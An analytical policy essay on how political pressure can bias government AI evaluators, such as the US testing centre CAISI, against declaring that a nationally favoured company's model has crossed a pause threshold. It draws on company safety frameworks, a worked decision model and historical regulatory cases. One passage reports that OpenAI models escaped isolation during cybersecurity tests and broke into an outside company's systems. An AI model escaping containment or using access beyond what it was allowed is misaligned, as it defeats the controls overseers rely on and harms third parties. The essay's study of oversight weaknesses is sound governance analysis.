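# Political pressure on government AI evaluators whose findings would halt a national champion

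## What a pause threshold is and who could declare it crossed

A pause threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must stop or hold back training, internal use or release. Leading AI companies have written such thresholds for themselves since 2023, and they also decide whether a model has crossed one. Some proposals for pausing AI development would give that decision to a state evaluator, a government body that tests AI models and reports what it finds, whether or not it has the power to give orders. The United States and the United Kingdom already have such bodies. But a government may also want its leading AI company to beat a foreign rival, and an honest report from its own evaluator could then stop that company.

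### A threshold in use

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to track three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework is meant to prevent harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

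A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattack if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI applied this definition in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI did this partly because of Astra and partly because other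 OpenAI models had escaped their isolation during earlier cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The episode can be read in the company's favour, since OpenAI slowed its most important product, at what it called great cost, on evidence it had gathered itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had informed the administration "voluntarily". But OpenAI also ran the evaluation, declared the threshold crossed, chose the remedy and judged it sufficient, and the "halt" turned out to be a delay to parts of the work. Under the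 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result, so no outsider has a vote. OpenAI has since promised to revise these rules, and in late September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a new framework as work in progress.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used to have a stricter rule. Its earlier policy committed it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the company promises to delay only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make a strong case that they have contained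 the risk. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision, and the board and an oversight trust join them when the argument for going ahead relies on what competitors are doing.

That change has already had a practical test of sorts. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-sale filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company based this on its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones. Under the present policy, a model that crosses this threshold triggers compulsory outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but not an automatic stop.

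### Why some people want an outside ruling

The plainest reason is conflict of interest, since the company that decides whether a stop is due would also lose money from it. The companies themselves put more weight on the risk that a firm that stops alone will lose ground to firms that do not. Anthropic gave this as its reason for abandoning the unconditional pledge, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

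An outside body could in principle judge every developer by the same standard. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

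People who agree that someone should be able to block a model can still disagree about how much harm would justify it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's confidential draft proposal to Congress set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The two figures serve different purposes, so the comparison is loose, but a gap of a hundredfold or more leaves politicians a lot to argue over.

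When Anthropic picks outside reviewers for its risk reports, it excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company and individuals with close personal ties to its staff, and it looks for reviewers with reasons to be candid. A government institute could meet the financial and personal criteria and still answer to a minister who needs the company to succeed.

### Testing, finding and ordering

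Public discussion often conflates testing a model, issuing a threshold finding and ordering a halt, which different people can do at different times and under different powers. Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording how it performs. A threshold finding is an evaluator's statement that a model has or has not crossed a pause threshold. A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop, and it may or may not rest on a threshold finding.

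The Astra case shows how much further testing and judgment can be needed to turn a test result into a finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. The assessment took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and it still depended on judgments about what counts as "many" or "hardened", which a test score cannot determine.

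An evaluator is probably most exposed to pressure when wording the finding. Falsifying a score takes a deliberate act and leaves traces, but a cautious editor can soften "meets" into "may be approaching", and the result may be quite defensible. Some thresholds leave even more room for interpretation than OpenAI's does. Anthropic rewrote its definition of automated research in July 2026 and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

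Findings and government orders also do not always go together. OpenAI's finding on Astra led to no government order. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Government testers had examined the technology, but, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, their evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

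Those testers work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST, the department's standards agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department has since renamed it again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.

- In the United States, CAISI can test models under voluntary agreements and report what it finds, but it cannot compel anyone, and the power to issue a halt order lies elsewhere in the government.
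- In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute can likewise test and report, and it too lacks direct regulatory powers.
- In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, with a scientific panel to alert it to risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.

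The European powers are the strongest of these, but they apply more to selling models than to developing them, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Most of the models in question also come from foreign companies, so the Commission is a poor test of whether an evaluator can rule against a domestic company.

Voluntary access could give CAISI enough evidence for a threshold finding, but CAISI has no assurance that a developer will keep cooperating after an unwelcome one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which covers the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them.

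### How a government comes to have a stake in the answer

A national champion is a domestic firm, not necessarily state-owned, whose success the government treats as a national interest. Officials show this by easing the firm's exports, defending it against foreign regulators, buying its products and talking about its market position as if it were the country's own. For example, the U.S. Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, justified large sales of advanced American chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by saying they would promote "continued American AI dominance".

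The race with China makes a halt harder for officials to accept. If they believe that the country whose companies build the strongest AI will gain a lasting military or economic advantage, they will see each month that the leading American developer is paused as a month's gain for China. Some of their information about the race comes from CAISI itself, which also assesses Chinese models and reports on the state of international competition.

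A government can favour an industry without favouring every company in it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the Secretary of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security" after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model. An evaluator working under these conditions may feel pressure to find fault with one company and overlook the same fault in another.

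A government can write its own stake in the AI industry into the evaluator's mandate. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for regulation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the same passage, he also promised to keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

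The statement makes CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI is to help industry write voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to compare American systems with adversaries' systems and look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems. Abroad, it is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The current NIST page lists these duties in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

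None of this instructs CAISI to clear a dangerous American model, and a case like Astra's falls within its remit. The government also has good reasons to want the truth about software that can break into critical systems. Other cases are harder. A pause threshold is meant to be crossed before harm occurs, which fits awkwardly with CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks, and AI that accelerates AI research is not among the examples. CAISI also has a duty to shield American technology from foreign regulation, and publishing a threshold finding would give foreign regulators their best evidence.

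### How pressure reaches an evaluator

Politicization means changing, suppressing or slanting an expert finding to suit a political preference, and it includes self-censorship. It rarely requires anyone to order a false result. Pressure can reach evaluators in six ways, most of which have recent examples at CAISI.

- Appointment and dismissal. Whoever picks the head of the evaluator, and can remove that person, can choose someone who will not cause trouble. In April 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, within days.
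- Budget. A small evaluator tests fewer models and loses staff to the companies it tests. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million and those of its British counterpart at almost six times as much.
- Mandate. Ministers can define which risks count. No statute sets out CAISI's present duties, so the executive can rewrite them by announcement, as it did in June 2025.
- Control of publication. A finding that nobody outside the government can read puts little pressure on anyone. In June 2026, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.
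- Moving the decision to another body. Officials can leave the evaluator's work untouched and decide the matter somewhere else, as they did with Mythos and Fable.
- Self-censorship. Staff who have watched any of the above may soften a conclusion before anyone asks them to. This route leaves the least evidence, because there is no instruction to find.

An insulation device is a rule or arrangement meant to keep political pressure from changing a finding, such as protection from dismissal or compulsory publication. Most such devices block only one or two of the routes that pressure can take. A director whom nobody can fire may still lose half the budget, and a report that must be published by law has no effect on a decision the president's advisers have already made.

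## Why a false alarm can cost an evaluator more than a missed danger

An evaluator can raise a false alarm by wrongly declaring that a model crossed the pause threshold, or it can miss a crossing that did happen. Dismissals, budget cuts and control of publication matter because they can make a false alarm worse than a missed crossing for the people who write the finding. A simple calculation gives an idea of how far this can shift even an honest evaluator's judgment.

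### The decision rule

Suppose that, after all its tests, the evaluator puts the probability of a crossing at p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing, and assume for now that a correct finding costs nothing. An evaluator that declares a crossing will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it stays silent, its expected cost is pM. Declaring is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

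p > F / (F + M)

How sure an evaluator should be before declaring that a model has crossed a danger threshold depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the evaluator should declare a crossing when its probability is above 50%. If a miss is far worse, the evaluator should declare one on much weaker evidence.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the harms. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to society, because a safe model sits idle for a while, and a missed crossing does 20. Society would then want a declaration whenever p, the probability of a crossing, is above 1/21, or about 5%.

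The losses are different for the institute that does the testing. The firm and the ministry both object to a false alarm immediately, so let F be 10. A missed crossing still does 20 units of damage, but suppose people blame the institute for it only one time in ten, because the harm comes later or nobody outside ever sees the test results. For the institute, M is then 2, so it declares a crossing only when p is above 10/12, or about 83%. If p is between 5% and 83%, society would want the institute to declare a crossing, but the institute has a reason not to.

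| Whose costs | F | M | Declare above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Institute with no protection | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Institute with protection from dismissal | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Institute with published findings only | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Institute with both | 3 | 10 | 23% |

In this example, protection from dismissal cuts F to 3. Publication raises the chance of blame for a miss to one half, because outsiders can later compare what the institute knew with what it concluded. Together they lower the bar much more than either does alone, but it stays well above society's 5%. Even if blame for a miss were certain, the bar would be 13% with an F of 3.

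It is optimistic to assume that a correct finding does the institute no harm. If a developer stops in time, the harm never happens, and nobody can prove that it would have. The ministry may be just as angry about a correct alarm as about a false one. In that case the institute incurs F every time it declares, and should declare only when p is above F/M. With an M of 2, declaring would never be worthwhile, with or without protection from dismissal. With both devices in place, the threshold for p would be 30%.

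Someone who takes the race with China seriously could reply that the harm to society from a false alarm is much greater than 1. If it were 10, society's bar would rise to 33%. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the institute's bar of 83%, which comes from the institute's exposure to blame.

An evaluator could avoid some of this by reporting only the probability p and letting whoever issues the halt order weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. But pause thresholds usually require a yes or a no, and a probability can easily get lost when experts pass their findings to politicians.

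### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected several hundred recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Scientists at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. By March they had found no human spread outside the camp, but vaccine makers needed a decision within weeks to produce enough doses for the next winter.

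According to the reconstruction in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), most of the CDC's outside advisers who met on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but did not tell each other these odds. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, called a pandemic a "strong possibility" in a memorandum. Two days after that, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

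The decision to prepare was defensible given the original odds, most of which were above the 5% in the example. Sencer made the same kind of comparison in words in his memorandum, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress paid for it.

The feared swine flu pandemic of 1976 never came. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, report that 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks. The budget was $137 million, which newspapers misreported as $1.9 billion. Doctors then found what looked like an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and on 7 February 1977 the new health secretary,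 Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

Sencer has an interest in how people remember the campaign, and a new administration may replace an agency head for several reasons. But Neustadt and Fineberg, whom Califano had asked to draw lessons from the campaign, found that people in Washington overwhelmingly remembered it as a "fiasco" or worse. They also found that the officials involved were still distressed more than a year later.

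The case only partly fits the worked example, because these officials expected beforehand to be blamed more for a miss than for a false alarm. A senior colleague warned Sencer that if a pandemic struck while the vaccine sat in storage, people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". The health secretary thought that no politician could face voters after dismissing a risk of "just two or five percent". Some CDC staff did see the danger of "crying wolf", and one described "a no-win situation".

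No powerful industry stood to lose from the campaign, which probably explains much of this. The manufacturers were selling the vaccine and later got the government to indemnify them against claims. A halt to a national champion would meet its strongest opposition on the first day. In 1976 most of the consequences of the false alarm came afterwards, and an official who had watched Sencer lose his job might well have set F higher the next time.

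The advisers also passed over a less drastic option. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would justify making the vaccine but keeping it in storage. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the question. Neustadt and Fineberg regard this as a lost opportunity. Sencer's staff had a serious counterargument, that flu could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. Still, a false alarm does less harm when the response is an intermediate step like this, which makes it easier to act on weak evidence. For an AI model, the equivalent might be to hold back release and restrict internal use while testing continues, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

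### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, flight-control software, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on a software fix.

On 3 December FAA staff estimated that if pilots had the directive but the fix never came, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA did not ground the aircraft. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months between the Lion Air crash and a second crash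 in March 2019.

That decision looks terrible in hindsight, but the estimate implied less short-term risk than the total suggests. The total was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and works out at roughly one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. By the FAA's own figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was only about 2%. An official who believed that could have decided to wait without considering Boeing's interests.

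The larger mistake was probably in the estimate. FAA staff assumed that 99 pilots out of 100 would react correctly if MCAS misfired. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allows four, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. A state evaluator that depends on a developer for its data could underestimate p for the same reason, and protecting its director from dismissal would not prevent that.

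The committee attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The committee could not establish which senior officials knew of the December estimate, and the FAA refused to say. The agency's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

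On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators then acted in this order:

- 11 March. China became the first country to ground the aircraft. The FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data on which to draw conclusions, and let the MAX keep flying.
- 12 March. Britain, France, Germany and others followed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), suspended flights from 19:00 UTC, and EASA called this "a precautionary measure". About three hours later the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
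- 13 March. President Trump announced that the United States would ground the aircraft, and the FAA issued the order that afternoon.

The regulators acted in the order one would expect if a grounding carried more political risk for the American regulator than for the others. The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* noted the FAA's reluctance to get tough with a major American manufacturer. Neither China nor Europe had to fear a domestic backlash for grounding a Boeing. Many people saw China's grounding as a move in its trade dispute with the United States, though Aviation Week's *Boeing 737 MAX Groundings Break Protocol And New Ground* rejected that interpretation.

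The FAA gave another explanation, that it waits for data. The press drew different conclusions from a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The Independent's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) stressed that individual engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding after the second crash. One had made a rough estimate that, according to an FAA official, suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. He never completed it, and managers never reviewed it. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* denied that managers had overridden anyone. It cited emails supporting the FAA's account and early information suggesting that MCAS might not have caused the second crash.

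Both explanations may be true. An agency that needs 83% certainty before it acts will ask for more data, and its staff may sincerely regard this as good science. The published record contains no instruction to protect Boeing. The visible political pressure came late and favoured grounding. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Trump called for an emergency order a day after Elwell had seen no basis for one, and the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019) says that Trump pre-empted his own regulators by announcing the order.

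According to Bahrami, Boeing showed him new evidence from the crash site that morning, and he went straight to Elwell to recommend grounding. But grounding had also become much easier politically by then. Boeing (2019) itself recommended suspending the whole fleet that day, so the FAA no longer had to act against the manufacturer's wishes.

The FAA eventually suffered heavily for the miss. It faced a long congressional investigation and a new law on aircraft certification, and the MAX stayed grounded until late 2020. Investigators can trace a plane crash to its cause within days or months, so the one-in-ten chance of blame in the worked example is far too low for aviation. Even so, the prospect of blame did not make the FAA act sooner. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the agency also declined to discuss the December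 2018 estimate, even with a National Academies of Sciences panel reviewing its methods.

### Drug approval and what decides the direction

Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, usually accuse it of the opposite bias. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims and the officials responsible can be identified, but patients who die waiting for a good drug often never learn that it could have saved them. Economists have argued since the 1970s that this makes the agency too cautious, because its staff suffer more for a missed danger than for a needless delay.

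Frances Kelsey became the FDA's best-known hero by refusing to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, despite repeated complaints from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. People could see what she had prevented because other countries had approved the drug. An AI evaluator whose halt order applied everywhere would have no such comparison to show what the order had prevented.

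A lot depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so delay keeps the product off the market. Airlines, by contrast, can keep flying a certified aircraft unless the FAA grounds it. An American AI developer does not need CAISI's approval to release a model, which puts CAISI closer to the FAA's position in 2019. A licensing law would make approval a requirement, and might do more to lower the evaluator's bar for raising an alarm than protecting its director would.

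Which error hurts an evaluator more also depends on who is harmed and how quickly they notice. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists brought together patients who were waiting for treatments and protested outside the FDA's offices, and the agency created faster routes to approval. The activists had made false alarms more damaging to the agency by organising the people they harmed. A national champion already has lawyers, lobbyists and a ministry to contest a false alarm, while the people a missed danger would hurt do not yet know who they are.

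The last factor is how easily anyone can trace the harm to the evaluator. A dangerous AI model might cause damage months after a favourable finding, through an unidentified user, and the developer could have altered the model in the meantime. Some missed dangers would be as obvious as a plane crash, such as a model breaking into a power grid on its own. For slower or more ambiguous harms, a one-in-ten chance of tracing them to the evaluator may be about right.

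### False alarms against firms out of favour

The argument so far assumes that the government wants the firm to succeed. If the government dislikes the firm, the evaluator can face pressure to find danger, and may report that a model crossed a threshold when it did not. The June 2026 order that blocked two Anthropic models may have been a false alarm of this sort, although CAISI's testers seem to have had little influence on it.

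The rule needs only one more term to cover this case. Let D be the price the institute pays for disappointing a ministry that wants a finding against the firm. The institute pays D whenever it stays silent, whatever the truth, so its expected cost of silence becomes pM + D, and it should declare a crossing when

p > (F − D) / (F + M)

Suppose only the firm would object to a false alarm, so F is 3, and M is still 2. If D is 2, the bar is 20%. If D exceeds F, the institute does better by declaring a crossing even when it is certain there was none. If the evidence puts p at 50%, the same unprotected institute would declare a crossing by the disfavoured firm but say nothing about the champion.

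Letting the evaluator report a danger on less evidence is therefore not enough, and a rule that punished only missed dangers would make trumped-up findings easier. Protecting the evaluator from dismissal should help prevent both errors, since it reduces the ministry's power to punish either answer. Publication could also help if the institute releases its evidence along with its conclusion. Outsiders could then see when it had ignored strong evidence against a favoured company or condemned another on weak evidence.

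## The US government's AI testing centre in 2025 and 2026

No law protects the director of CAISI from dismissal or obliges the centre to publish what it finds. Between April and November 2026, CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing assessments, and the president gave another agency the main role in deciding which models need early government testing. Officials explained some of these steps on the record, but only anonymous sources have explained the others.

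### The renaming and the first change of director

CAISI published little about American models even before the Trump administration. In 2024, under President Biden, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

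The institute kept testing models after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports, although many had expected it to turn from AI safety to promoting AI. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises two evaluations that CAISI published in September 2025 and May 2026, both about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The US government had no reason to object to bad news about a Chinese model, so these evaluations provide little evidence about whether CAISI could have published similar findings about an American one.

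Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had left the job by Thursday. A Commerce Department official thanked him and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Unnamed sources gave the Washington Post another account, which is quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said the White House had forced Burns out, that officials there were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, publicly drew the same conclusion and called the decision a "dumb but predictable own goal".

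If the Post's sources are right, the objection to Burns was about Anthropic in particular, which was in open conflict with the administration. A government may reasonably hesitate to let a recent employee of an AI company run the office that tests that company's models, but Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, according to Ball. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer still listed him in that post after Burns had left. Burns's successors could conclude that a favourable finding about Anthropic might also count against them.

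Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as director, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was qualified for the job.

### The testing agreements and the missing web page

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms. The five agreements gave CAISI access to models from leading American developers, all under terms that reflected Lutnick's directives and the president's AI Action Plan.

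Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link produced an error message on 11 May and later led to CAISI's general site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered questions. The agreements seem to have stayed in effect, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing models.

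The page disappeared during a dispute over who should do the testing. The administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role, according to unnamed sources in Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*. Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House as national cyber director, had proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Lawfare said the proposal made a lot of sense given the agencies' expertise, but noted that CAISI had a head start. The timing suggests that the dispute and the page's disappearance are linked, though no official has confirmed this.

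### Executive Order 14409

President Trump settled part of the dispute on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 covers the testing of new models.

1. **A classified benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. They must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.
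2. **A threshold.** They must also determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on this second list.
3. **Voluntary early access.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.
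4. **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The NSA director sets the threshold, but it is slightly unclear whether the director also decides which models have crossed it. Either way, CAISI does not make the final decision.

When a model crosses the order's threshold and becomes a covered frontier model, the government gets to see it early, but the developer can still release it afterwards whatever the tests found. A developer can also decline to take part. An earlier draft reportedly allowed for 90 days of review, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The threshold also concerns only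 cyber capability, so being able to help someone build a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

In practice the administration has had more leverage than the order gives it. Transformer reports that, besides blocking Anthropic's models that June, the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with CAISI again playing only a minor role.

The NSA director probably has little to fear from a false alarm under this order, because designating a model delays the developer by a month at most, and only if the developer consents. That would change if the president or Congress attached a halt order to the designation. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than most agencies, but it would be an awkward judge of Anthropic because it is part of the department in dispute with the company.

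A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It has since declined to hand over key documents after a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model on them. But if the threshold is also secret, officials could raise it after seeing a national champion's results without anyone outside knowing.

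### The end of public assessments

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of the officials, according to Gizmodo. CAISI could continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, responded that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the instruction.

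The security case for the pause is serious. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed account of what a model can break into would help criminals and foreign governments. These concerns are a weaker reason to withhold a one-line finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI publicly announced its own finding on Astra, and a government evaluator could have said as much without revealing any methods.

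The pause has also outlasted the reason for it. The agencies completed the framework in August, but in November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

Some results have still reached the public. In August a letter from Representative Khanna (2026) quoted a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and its British counterpart. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna accused CAISI of refusing to publish findings about how Chinese models manipulate content. If he is right, the restriction does not benefit only American companies.

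In October Scale AI, a private company, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale reported the scores. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy decisions was the government's job. Partnerships like this could keep some evidence public while CAISI is silent, though a company's scores cannot replace a state evaluator's judgment that a model is too dangerous.

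### A vacant post and a line to the White House

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of CAISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Raman had been at NIST for less than three weeks. Quartz (2026) reports that the department gave no reason for the resignation and that a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment. Khanna cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Fall and Burns, but the department says Fall resigned, and the case that he was ousted looks much weaker than it does for Burns.

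The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but by 8 November it had not done so, and Raman was still doing both jobs. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that CAISI was missing from the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", a new White House clearinghouse that looks for software vulnerabilities and manages access to certain advanced models.

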